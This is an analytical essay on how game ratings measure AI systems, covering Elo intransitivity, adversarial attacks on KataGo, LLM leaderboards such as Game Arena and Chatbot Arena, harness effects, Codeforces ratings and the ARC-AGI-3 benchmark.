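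The remainder is a pure rock–paper–scissors loop of 100 points per pairing. The actual results contain no loop, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that players in real games often have a clear order, but the gaps between them don't add up. So a rating list can rank everyone correctly and still give bad predictions.

Larger groups leave more room for such errors. The formulas in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) imply that ten players have 45 pairwise leads, and that ratings can account for only nine independent dimensions of them. The other 36 are cyclic. Most of these may be close to zero in practice, but this has to be checked against data. The paper also cites a finding that ratings may never settle if a matchmaker chooses opponents by current rating, as public ladders do.

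Balduzzi and colleagues extend Elo by giving each player two extra numbers, a and b, and adding a_A × b_B − b_A × a_B to the rating difference between A and B. This term changes sign when the players swap places, so it can represent a loop. They tested the method, mElo, on seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. Three of the eight formed a loop:

| Pairing (win rate of the program named first) | Actual | Elo | mElo |
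|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while mElo picks the right one in all three. Some improvement was to be expected, because mElo fits three numbers per program instead of one.

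The choice of opponents can also distort a rating. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games. All three have equal ratings. If an identical copy of C is added, B gains an easy opponent and A gains a hard one, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 180 points above A. That gap implies that B should score 74% against A, but B actually scores 1%.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to prevent this. It finds the mixture of players that no opponent in the table can beat on average, and scores every player against that mixture. The two copies of C share C's weight, so A, B and C stay level. However, the method can only use opponents in the table, so before Wang and colleagues trained their attacker, it would have missed KataGo's weakness just as Elo did.

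### Are there fewer loops at the top?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that loops matter less as players get stronger. They picture a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of strategies that beat one another in loops. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies are very bad. It is widest at middling skill, where many styles counter one another, and narrows again towards perfect play.

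"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long loops, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first, exist among strategies of middling strength. In Go, two players could use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following. Each then looks up whether it should win or lose against the other and plays accordingly. The early moves can carry about 1,000 bits, enough for a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play like this in a real game, so the proof shows how complicated Go can be but not how often people or programs run into loops.

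The evidence for the narrow tip comes from experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players for each game they examined, mainly by varying how far search programs looked ahead and changing their random choices. The results had the predicted shape in the real games, but the Go board was only 3 × 3. More importantly, apart from players designed to lose, the search programs were all designed to play well, so the sample was unlikely to include an attacker that plays badly in general but exploits one opponent. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in chess, but it treated each band of Elo ratings as a single strategy, which averages out any individual player's unusual match-ups.

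Wang and colleagues present their loop as evidence against the idea that highly skilled play is mostly free of intransitivity. In the strictest version of the spinning top, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. KataGo, the attacker and the amateurs would all have to be in the same layer, which makes the layers useless as a measure of skill. Defenders of the theory can reply that KataGo may still be far from perfect play, and that the loops disappear only above its level. That could be true, but it wouldn't help determine whether a particular superhuman program has a weakness.

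The theory may still be right about players who are all trying to play good Go. Their ratings can then predict the results of games between them well, even though they would not predict results against a specialised attacker.

### What can "superhuman" claim?

One defence of match results is that professionals look for weaknesses. Pim Niemeijer had time to look for one over twenty games against Ataraxos, which makes his defeat more convincing than a loss in a single sitting. But professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its blindness to rings before their attack. So even years of expert use are only moderate evidence that a program has no such weakness, and twenty games are much weaker evidence.

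Human champions also have bad match-ups. Czarnecki and colleagues expect players of equal overall skill to have lopsided records against each other because their styles differ. But a champion who loses to a trick can work out what went wrong before the next game. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack. The KataGo network under attack never changed, so the same trick worked hundreds of times. The attacker could also practise against an exact copy of its opponent for as long as its developers wanted, which no challenger can do against a human champion. A program that learned during a match might do better, and Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defences of this kind.

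In some games, including limit hold'em, researchers can calculate a program's exploitability, which measures how badly it does against its worst possible opponent. This isn't feasible in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Training an attacker gives only a lower bound on how often a program can be beaten. One attacker won 97% of its games against the 2022 KataGo network playing at 4,096 visits, and a better attacker might win more. A failed attack doesn't prove that a program is safe, because a different attacker might succeed. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker. Researchers can compare this figure across programs, but it can fall whenever someone invents a method of attack that needs less computing power.

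The title of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* makes sense if "superhuman" means that no human can beat the program. The 2022 version of KataGo failed that standard, because Pelrine beat it regularly. But it seems more useful to keep the word for average-case strength, as most people do, and to report the worst case separately. KataGo was superhuman in ordinary play, but someone who had learned one strategy could beat it. A claim that nobody can beat a program needs either a calculated limit on its losses or, at a minimum, a serious attempt to train an attacker, with the attacker's computing power, access to the program and best win rate stated.

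## What do game ratings say about language models?

Engineers built Stockfish to play chess and KataGo to play Go, and neither program can do anything else. A large language model learns mainly from text, and companies sell it for writing, programming and answering questions. If it also plays chess well, it may be using abilities it acquired for other purposes. This possibility has made games interesting as tests again, long after specialised programs overtook the best human players.

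Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched Game Arena in August 2025, presents games as a way to avoid leaked answers, saturated tests and subjective votes. Google says the chess engine Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt", so the models have plenty of room to improve.

The argument is weaker if developers train their models on the games in question, which outsiders usually can't check. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be. They gave language models 1,000 Go positions and counted an answer as correct if it was one of KataGo's candidate moves. The best general-purpose model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, got 34.3% right, while a program that imitates human beginners got 67.4%.

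A small language model got 1.4% of Go moves right before it was trained on ten million Go positions, mixed with examples of reasoning about mathematics and programming. Afterwards it got 88.1% right. It also did well on tests of mathematics, so no one could have told from its general ability that it had been trained on Go. A sudden jump on a game leaderboard could also come from training on that game.

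### From one chess list to ten games

Game Arena opened with a knockout exhibition between eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won, but its ranking came from a larger tournament in which every model played every other. According to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, the models received only text, had no tools and played more than 40 games per pairing, though Google had announced over a hundred. o3 ranked first with an estimated human rating of 1686, and xAI's Grok 4 was second with 1395. The gap implies that o3 would score about 84% against Grok 4.

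*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess rankings by February 2026. Game Arena also added poker and Werewolf, a conversation game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. A model has to spot lies as a villager and tell them as a werewolf.

Kelly writes that language models play chess by pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do, and points out that their written reasoning mentions king safety and pawn structure. Such mentions are weak evidence about how the models choose moves, because a model trained on many chess books can use the vocabulary whether or not those ideas led to its move.

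A November 2026 paper by Plomecka and colleagues covers 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models played 147,015 matches in ten games: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, Dark Hex, poker, a bargaining game and two team games, one about word associations and one about collecting coins. Werewolf is not among the ten. At the companies' prices, the matches cost about $1.44 million, and poker accounted for 72.5% of that because each match lasts 100 hands.

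### One rating for ten games

Plomecka and colleagues reduce every match to a win, a draw or a loss and fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the games. Poker and bargaining supplied about 40% of the matches, so an unweighted fit would mostly measure those two games. They therefore weight each match by 1/N, where N is the number of matches in that game, so that all ten games count equally. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a combined rating of 424.1, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 361.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 356.1.

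The scheduler decides how many matches each pair of models still needs. For each game, it works roughly as follows:

1. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results so far.
2. For each pair, it divides the estimated rating gap by its standard error and converts the result into a confidence q that it has the two models in the right order.
3. If q is at most 0.95, the pair keeps its full target of T matches in each seating order.
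4. Above that, the target shrinks to T × (1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95)/0.05.

In chess, T is 20. A gap of two standard errors gives q = 0.977 and reduces the target only to 16, while a gap of three gives q = 0.9987 and reduces it to 1. Across the ten games, pairs within 40 points of each other played 95.6% of the maximum number of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. The scheduler used an average of only 1,462 games and put 98.9% of the pairs of models in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly gave 97.9%. But the scheduler's ratings were slightly further from those of the full tournament, with a typical error of 36 points instead of 34, and measuring progress requires knowing how much stronger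 one model is than another.

Another difficulty is that adding new models can move the zero point. In the first release, with 23 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the weakest and had a rating of 0. By November, GPT-6 Luna was the weakest. Setting Luna to zero would have lowered every rating by 77.8 points. Plomecka and colleagues instead chose 15 models whose versions and software had not changed, and kept those models' average rating at its original 165.49.

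This fixes the level of the list, but each model's rating can still change. GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6 between the two releases, although the model itself hadn't changed, because its results against new opponents didn't fit its old rating. Game Arena also retired three of the 15 models in October 2026, so they no longer play. A language model may become unavailable when the company that runs it switches it off, whereas anyone can keep a copy of an old chess engine.

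A single combined rating also cannot describe these models' strength in every game. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same combined ratings, 247.0 and 243.3. In direct matches, Opus won 54, drew 1 and lost 13 across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, but it lost all eight chess games and lost at poker by 118 matches to 82.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the combined list but comes last of 39 models at Dots and Boxes, where players take turns drawing lines and claim the squares they complete. It wrote more per turn than any other model in that game, so it may have hit a limit on answer length, or it may just play badly. The top three models on the combined list had not played poker, because the poker data stop in early October.

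Even the choice of matches affects the combined rating. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it again, generating its new results from its known strength in each game. The top three models were then rated 61 to 71 points lower. The simulated scheduler had stopped their one-sided pairings after very few matches, so close contests made up more of their records and pulled their ratings towards the middle. A difference of 60 points on the combined list may therefore be partly due to the schedule.

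### Why 1647.7 is not a human rating

On the separate chess list of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 1647.7, and o3 has 931.1. Carbon's lead of 717 points corresponds to an expected score of about 98% against o3. In August 2025, o3 was rated 1686, so comparing Carbon's rating with that earlier one would wrongly suggest a slight decline.

The August figure was an estimate on a human scale, while Carbon's 1647.7 is its lead over the weakest model on the list, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Game Arena removed the three weakest models and kept the other results, Claude Opus 4.7 would become the zero point, and Carbon's rating would drop to about 1364 even though its play hadn't changed. The zero point is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from −111 to 78.

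Using o3 to estimate Carbon's rating on a human scale gives very different results depending on which rating for o3 is used. Adding Carbon's lead of 717 to o3's human rating of 1686 gives 2403, about professional level by Plaat's landmarks. But another project estimated o3's rating at only 758 on the scale of chess.com, a large online chess site. Adding the same lead to that rating gives 1475, which is below Plaat's mid-level player.

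Neither sum is a usable estimate. The 758 is for o3 at low reasoning effort, playing through different software and rated on a different human scale. The 717-point lead comes entirely from games between language models, and rating gaps between programs can be much wider when they play each other than when they play people. The list is good evidence that Carbon plays far better than o3, but with no people in the pool, it doesn't show whether Carbon would beat an ordinary club player.

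### Restoring the link with engines

The 758 comes from *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), which used the engine Dragon to place language models on a human rating scale. Dragon has 25 skill levels. Its developers put level 1 at about 250 on the chess.com scale and each later level 125 points above the one before, so level 10 is about 1375.

Most models played too poorly to face even the weakest level. Kolasani and colleagues first had each model play 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Of the 44 models in their main comparison, only ones trained to reason at length before answering scored above 50%. The reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, and the others won less than 1%.

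The best models then played 30 games against each of several Dragon levels. Kolasani and colleagues calculated ratings from the total scores. They rated o3 at low effort, which played levels 1 to 5 and level 10, at 758, which they describe as slightly above average for chess.com and far below master level. With 30 games per level, chance leaves a margin of error of about 70 points either way.

The conversion from Dragon's levels to human ratings could easily be a larger source of error. It dates from 2020, assumes equal steps between levels, and may not hold when Dragon's opponents are language models instead of people.

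The project's website, *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, also uses the random player as an anchor, after rating it through games against Dragon. This lets the site rate models too weak to play Dragon, but it adds another doubtful step to the calculation. A model that can't checkmate a random opponent may still play sensible openings against a person, and Elo's formula can't represent that difference. The site warns that chess.com ratings are not comparable with FIDE's.

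In September 2025, Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. There seems to be no published human-equivalent rating for Gemini 4 Carbon, which is much stronger than the models in these tests. Cost can't be the main obstacle to getting one, since 400 games against engines would cost about $2,700. Carbon's chess moves cost about 16 cents each, and a typical Game Arena game takes 42 moves per side.

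Go researchers can also use opponents from a series of KataGo versions trained to imitate people at 27 ranks, from beginner to top professional. These versions should make more humanlike mistakes than an ordinary engine with its search cut short. Ma and colleagues used them to support their claim that their trained model plays at professional level. The results are impressive for a language model, but these opponents were all programs rather than professionals looking for weaknesses, and only games against professionals could settle the claim.

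### Illegal moves

Practically every human with a chess rating knows the rules, so differences in human ratings have almost nothing to do with knowing them. For language models, breaking the rules can matter more than choosing bad moves. Against the random player, the models without special reasoning training lost 72% of their games by failing to give a valid answer within the allowed attempts, and fewer than 3% by checkmate.

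Such losses distort ratings more when the opponent is weaker. Suppose a model forfeits one game in ten regardless of whom it plays. Against an equal opponent, its score drops from 50% to 45%, which lowers its rating by 35 points. Against a much weaker opponent, it can't score more than 90%, so it will never appear more than about 380 points stronger, however well it plays its other games.

The testers' rules also affect how many games a model forfeits. Kolasani and colleagues allow three attempts at each step and let the model ask for a list of legal moves, while Game Arena allows four attempts. A model that usually corrects itself on the fourth attempt would get a higher rating on Game Arena for that reason alone.

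### The harness

The harness, the software that shows a model the board and passes on its moves, can affect the model's score more than one would expect. Kolasani and colleagues repeated the games against the random player with two models, changing one part of the set-up at a time. The table shows the share of points each model scored.

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard: the model asks for the board and the legal moves | 61.7% | 73.3% |
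| The prompt already contains both, so the model only has to move | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| The board appears in a compact standard notation | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| No list of legal moves is available | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| The prompt also contains the previous moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |

The simplest set-up raises o4-mini's score by the equivalent of about 400 Elo points. Each figure comes from only 30 games, so the smaller differences in the table could be luck, but o4-mini's gain probably isn't. Removing the list of legal moves seems to hurt one model and help the other, so no single correction would make results from different harnesses comparable.

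Game Arena provides a larger test of the same effect. In September 2026, it moved eight models to a new harness and replayed their matches. All eight rose on the combined list, by 20.6 to 101.3 points, while the average rating of the 15 models that weren't moved was held fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most and moved from 21st to 13th among the 23 models of the first release. The model itself hadn't changed, so comparing its two ratings as if they measured the same thing would wrongly suggest that it had improved.

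Using a better harness isn't necessarily cheating, because a model that understands chess but misreads the board's format gets a lower rating that underestimates its chess skill. That lower rating is the relevant one only when the aim is to test whether the model can cope with an awkward interface. Kolasani and colleagues deliberately test both abilities at once, which makes their ratings less useful as measures of chess skill alone.

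### Thinking time and memory

Human chess has standard time limits, but language models differ greatly in how much they write before each move. Text length is usually counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table shows six models from Game Arena's chess list.

| Model | Chess rating (weakest model = 0) | Tokens per turn | Cost per turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1647.7 | 16,255 | 16.0¢ |
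| GPT-6 Astra | 1436.6 | 6,684 | 30.7¢ |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1372.2 | 2,993 | 2.7¢ |
| GPT-5.5 | 1245.4 | 13,786 | 40.5¢ |
| o3 | 931.1 | 19,572 | 15.4¢ |
| Grok 4.7 | 844.1 | 29,989 | 17.2¢ |

Differences in how long models think don't explain their ranking. Grok 4.7 writes ten times as much per turn as Gemini 4 Argon but is rated more than 500 points lower. However, the same model usually does better when it thinks more. Kolasani and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort from low to high improved its results against the random player by up to 20%. Higher effort also made some OpenAI models more likely to run out of time, which counted as a loss against Dragon but not against the random player.

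Differences in token use complicate the comparison between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the four board games that Opus dominated, it used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol. In poker and bargaining, where Sol did better, Sol used more than twice as many as Opus. The models may have different strengths, or each may have done better simply because it reasoned more. Testers would have to give both models the same token budget in every game to separate the two explanations.

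Game Arena added games that start from set positions because of memorised openings. These probably matter less in LLM Chess, where the standard set-up shows the model only the current position and a random opponent leaves the known lines almost immediately. In games against Dragon, a model could still recognise a common opening position and reply from memory.

### Competitive programming and its human ladder

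Competitive programming has a large pool of rated people, which Game Arena's chess list lacks. On the website Codeforces, contestants write programs to solve a set of problems, usually within two or three hours, and automatic tests check the answers. The site rates contestants on an Elo-like scale according to where they finish.

In February 2025, OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gave o1 a Codeforces rating of 1673 and o3 a rating of 2724, higher than 99.8% of contestants. A year later, Google announced a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Codeforces calls people rated above 3000 legendary grandmasters, so by this measure a language model joined the best human contestants within about a year.

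OpenAI's ratings come from simulated contests. The model solves problems from past contests, and researchers work out where it would have finished. They can then find the rating at which Elo's formula predicts that position. Suppose 1,000 people took part, all rated 1600, and the model would have come tenth. Nine people finished ahead of it, so a typical contestant had a 0.9% chance of beating it, which gives the model a rating of about 2417.

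If the model had come second, its rating would be about 2800, and if it had come first, no finite rating would fit. Near the top, a difference of a few places can change the rating by hundreds of points. In many Codeforces contests, problems lose value as time passes and wrong submissions lower the score, so the model's place depends on how the researchers count its time and failed attempts. In a live contest, the site times the model and counts its failed attempts.

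When a model enters contests live, researchers also can't choose the contests afterwards, and nobody has published solutions to the problems yet. In a simulation, researchers can use contests held after the model's training data ends, but readers have to trust that no solutions leaked into the data. Readers also need to know how many solutions the model wrote before submitting one, because writing hundreds and picking the most promising is a different feat from writing just one.

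The best test would be to enter one fixed model in many live contests, as the Generals.io team did on its ladder. But Codeforces has restricted AI use in its contests since 2024, so a company would need the organisers' cooperation. Until such a test is run, the 731-point gap between Google's figure and OpenAI's is a rough indication of progress, because it may partly reflect differences in the contests and test conditions. Those differences seem very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

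### Can companies game a leaderboard?

Even a well-designed rating can mislead if companies choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking that uses the same Bradley–Terry model, users see two anonymous answers to their question and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025.

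"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and luck gave each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be expected to be about 20 points above the models' true strength. A company that tested only one version would not have its expected score raised in this way.

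Companies also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models that anyone can download received 29.7% combined. This matters because developers can train on the questions users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling Chatbot Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard itself might be smaller.

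The organisers had effectively removed 205 of the 243 models from further comparisons, although they officially listed only 47 as removed. Singh and colleagues show that such removals can make Bradley–Terry ratings unreliable. For instance, if users' questions become harder over time, a model removed early was never tested on the harder questions used to rate later models.

Several of the authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, and they began the study after noticing that users rarely saw one of those models. They disclose this, and anyone can check much of the evidence against public data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That may be partly true, but it doesn't follow from selective publication and unequal data, which could also distort a ranking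 based on sound judgements.

Fixed rules decide who wins a game, so a model can't raise its rating by being persuasive. The rules also make private data less valuable, because any developer can use them to generate as many positions as it likes. Chess doesn't change from month to month, so old results remain comparable with new ones, provided the harness hasn't changed.

A game leaderboard needs a rule against a company entering 27 versions of a model and publishing the best result, because the rules of chess don't prevent it. Using separate games to select a version and to rate it officially would help. Game Arena's harnesses are open source, so a company can test its versions itself and enter its favourite. If that version did well in the company's tests only by luck, that luck won't carry over to the official matches.

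Game Arena's models also play different numbers of matches, from 3,739 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 10,774 for Grok 4.5. Its scheduler assigns more matches where the models' ranking is uncertain, similar to what Singh and colleagues recommend for Chatbot Arena. The November paper names the six models that Game Arena retired and keeps their results in the ratings.

The organisers' interests remain a concern. Kelly calls Game Arena independent, but Google owns Kaggle, employees of Google DeepMind and Kaggle wrote the November paper, and Google's models hold the first two places on the combined list. This doesn't suggest the results are wrong, and outsiders can inspect the software. But the organisers choose the games, the harness and the weights, and repeating the matches independently would cost over a million dollars.

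## Does skill at a game show general capability?

Google presented Game Arena as a way to measure AI intelligence, not just skill at chess or poker. This makes sense only if playing well requires abilities that are useful outside the game. AI researchers have assumed this since the 1950s, mostly because it seems to be true of people.

### The old inference from chess

In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described chess as the intellectual game par excellence. They wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual work. This assumes that because people have to think to play chess well, a machine that plays well must think too.

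Skill at a game doesn't necessarily show general capability, because a program may be able to play well in ways that people can't. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted their program to consider only a few moves, each for a reason, as a person does. Deep Blue instead examined about 200 million positions per second. Plaat, who wrote his thesis on game-playing programs, explains that they have just two main parts, a search function that looks ahead and an evaluation function that scores the positions it reaches. He remembers wondering whether intelligence could be so simple. It seems more likely that chess requires less intelligence than people thought, at least from a player that can calculate so fast.

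In 1997, the AI pioneer John McCarthy complained in *Science* that computer chess had become a sport. The mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of AI, because geneticists study fruit flies, which are cheap and breed quickly. McCarthy compared chess programmers to geneticists who breed fruit flies for racing and produce fast flies but little science.

In 2012, the historian Nathan Ensmenger argued that chess shaped what AI researchers discovered, much as the choice of a laboratory animal shapes what biologists discover. Chess was cheap to study, and its rating scale and human experts made programs easy to compare. But searching many moves ahead improved chess programs the most, so researchers concentrated on that and learned less about how people choose which moves to consider.

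Research on other games led to other methods. Plaat describes how Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of checking every move, transformed computer Go from 2006. In 2013, a neural network learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks. McCarthy's complaint therefore seems fair about competitive chess but not about games research as a whole.

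A game result can support three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system is skilled at this game | Results against opponents of known strength, under stated conditions |
| The method can learn games | Success at many games, including ones its developers did not know in advance, with the amount of practice stated |
| The system has abilities that are useful beyond games | Larger gains on unrelated tasks from game training than from the same amount of other training |

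Ratings and champion matches are direct evidence only for the claim about skill at one game.

### Are good chess players more intelligent?

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Chess skill had similar correlations with short-term memory and mental speed. The correlation with fluid reasoning means that differences in reasoning account for only about 6% of the variation in chess skill. If both follow a bell curve, a player with above-average reasoning has about a 58% chance of being above average at chess.

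The correlation between skill and reasoning was about 0.32 among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones. Ranked players may differ less in reasoning ability, which would lower the correlation. Whatever the cause, a rating is a poor guide to which of two tournament players is more intelligent.

Even a strong correlation between game skill and general ability in people wouldn't tell us much about machines. People learn chess with the same brain they use for everything else, so good reasoning can help them at chess and at other tasks. A chess engine can be excellent at chess without being able to do anything else.

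The evidence that learning chess makes people better at other things is also weak. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren and found an average benefit of about 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. But hardly any studies compared chess with another new activity, so the benefit might have come from the novelty or extra attention. A randomised trial in 100 English primary schools found no effect on mathematics a year after the lessons ended. This trial is much better evidence than the smaller studies, and it suggests that chess lessons mainly improve pupils' skill at chess.

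### Skill that developers can buy

In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a fixed task doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can improve that skill by adding training data or writing their own knowledge into the program. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given the knowledge it started with, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differ from that experience.

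Two programs could have the same chess rating of 2000 even if one reached it after 1,000 practice games and the other after 10 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first program learned far more efficiently. But if its developers had given it a good evaluation function, it might have had little left to learn.

Famous game programs look much less impressive when judged by how much practice they needed. DeepMind's AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero used roughly 240 lifetimes of practice.

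It is hard to decide what counts as experience under Chollet's definition. An adult who learns chess has already spent decades solving other problems and has a brain shaped by evolution. Someone who just wants the best move has no reason to care how much the program practised. Efficiency matters more to anyone who wants to know how a system would cope with something new.

### One method, many games

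AlphaZero is the best evidence against the objection that game programs depend on built-in knowledge. In 2018, DeepMind reported that the same algorithm had learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules, without human games or advice on strategy. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. It also beat the leading shogi program, Elmo, and an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero.

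MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, had to learn how its moves would change the game because it couldn't use the rules to look ahead. It matched AlphaZero's strength in chess, shogi and Go, and also learned to play 57 Atari games. Its main Atari results took 20 billion frames of practice per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed.

However, each trained network could play only its own game, so DeepMind had to train another from scratch to go from chess to Go. AlphaZero and MuZero are therefore strong evidence that one method can learn many games, but no evidence that a trained chess program can use its skill elsewhere. Many practical tasks also lack the clear scores and almost unlimited practice that these games offered.

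Large language models are more general in this respect because a single trained model can play all ten games in Game Arena. Its skill may vary greatly from game to game, however.

### Games that nobody has practised

If testers keep a game's rules secret until play begins, developers cannot prepare for it. In 1992, Barney Pell built a system that generated new chess-like games for this purpose. From 2005 to 2016, a Stanford University project ran an annual competition in general game playing, in which programs received the rules of each game in a formal language and had to work out how to play it. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won three times.

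Many of these programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no prior knowledge of good strategy. The competition was a good test of methods for playing new games, but it mainly compared programs with one another, so its results don't show how well they played compared with people. The programs also received complete rules, so they never had to discover the goal.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that tests whether a player can discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, made the games and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers avoid words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones.

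Scores depend on how many actions a player needs in a game it has never seen:

1. For each level completed, divide the human baseline by the number of actions the model took.
2. Cap the result at 1.15, so that an unexpected shortcut can't dominate the score, and square it.
3. Average the levels of the game, giving later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
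4. Cap the game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, and average over all games.

For example, suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first three of five levels but needs twice as many actions on the last two. It gets full marks for the first three levels and a quarter of the marks for the last two, so its score is 55%. A model that completed only the first three levels would get at most 40%.

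The foundation set the human baseline by testing members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the middle result among those who completed it. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two people finished every level.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. If only 10% of people could finish a game, at least two of ten testers would still finish it about 26% of the time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a lower human figure, but the estimate is plausible because many testers didn't finish.

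### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best language models scored almost nothing when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, still scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Progress then became very fast:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
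| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The Opus 5 score comes from Strands Agents, an open-source project that makes harness software. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed four models above 97%, with GPT-6.2 at 100%.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same private games but different harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Across reasoning settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and at least 96.7% with the provider's.

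OpenAI complained about the standard harness in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. ARC Prize replied that standard conditions without provider-specific settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

The standard harness seems better for comparing models, but the provider's harness is more suitable for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could also remember their thinking from one move to the next. The Next Web's title, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because preserving Astra's reasoning doesn't give it a winning strategy. To measure progress since March, though, 62.7% is a much better figure than 99.9%.

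Some harnesses add knowledge of the games. A team at Duke University built one around a few public games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, compared with 0% without it. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Results like these reflect the developers' work as well as the model's ability.

### How general is success at ARC-AGI-3?

With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected that models might solve the games but still need many more actions than people. Astra's result is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games quickly.

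But counting actions captures only part of Chollet's idea of efficiency, because it leaves out what the model learned before the test. It also leaves out computing power. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each success. We could therefore call Astra more efficient than the testers in its use of actions, even though it cost far more per game.

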